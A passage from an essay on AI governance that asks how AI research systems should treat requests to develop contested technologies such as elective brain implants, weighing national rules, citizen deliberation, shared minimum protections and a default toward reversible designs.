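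OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as one way of improving its rulebook, which changes over time. The American participants' principles in Collective Constitutional AI put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic's did. But rules about fair discussion apply to what a model writes for a user. None of the 12 principles Hitzig and colleagues list deals with whether an AI should help develop a technology that much of the public rejects.

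### When one decision affects everyone

Suppose a company asks an AI research system to design a brain implant for healthy people. A system that only described the range of opinion would not answer the request. A steerable system would help any company that said it favoured implants. If a system matched public opinion by helping with 20% of requests, a company that asked ten times would have an 89% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

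Disagreement about promoting implants is easier to handle than disagreement about developing them. If assistants never promote implants unprompted, people who want one can still ask about it, and everyone else is left alone. No position on building the technology is as neutral, because refusing to help also imposes a choice on those who want it. Four approaches could help, but each has a serious weakness.

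Each country could set its own rules on which technologies AI systems may develop or sell there. This respects national majorities and lets countries learn from one another's mistakes. But a design developed in a permissive country can spread to stricter ones, and people can travel for surgery. Local rules therefore work better for deciding who may use implants than for deciding whether anyone should invent them.

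In a deliberative process, randomly chosen citizens from many countries could hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a rule. Their views would be better informed than those of poll respondents asked about a chip without an explanation of it. The objection is that organisers choose the experts and the questions, and a few hundred people have no authority to bind everyone else. OpenAI kept the final say in its project. Deliberation would carry more weight if governments agreed beforehand to respond publicly to the recommendations.

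**Shared minimum protections.** Countries that disagree about implants might still agree on informed consent, safety testing, privacy of brain data and a right to refuse. These protections would allow development while limiting its potential harm. But agreement may disappear once the rules become specific. Countries already differ widely on whether employers may require enhancement, so even a right to refuse an implant at work would be controversial.

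**Keeping choices reversible.** AI systems could prioritize wearable devices, removable implants and research into safe removal, and hold back from work on permanent changes. This is the strongest candidate for a default while people disagree, because both sides can still change course. But it isn't neutral, because it delays permanent devices that some people want and that might work better. It also protects individuals more than societies, because few workers would be free to remove an implant once employers expected them to have one.
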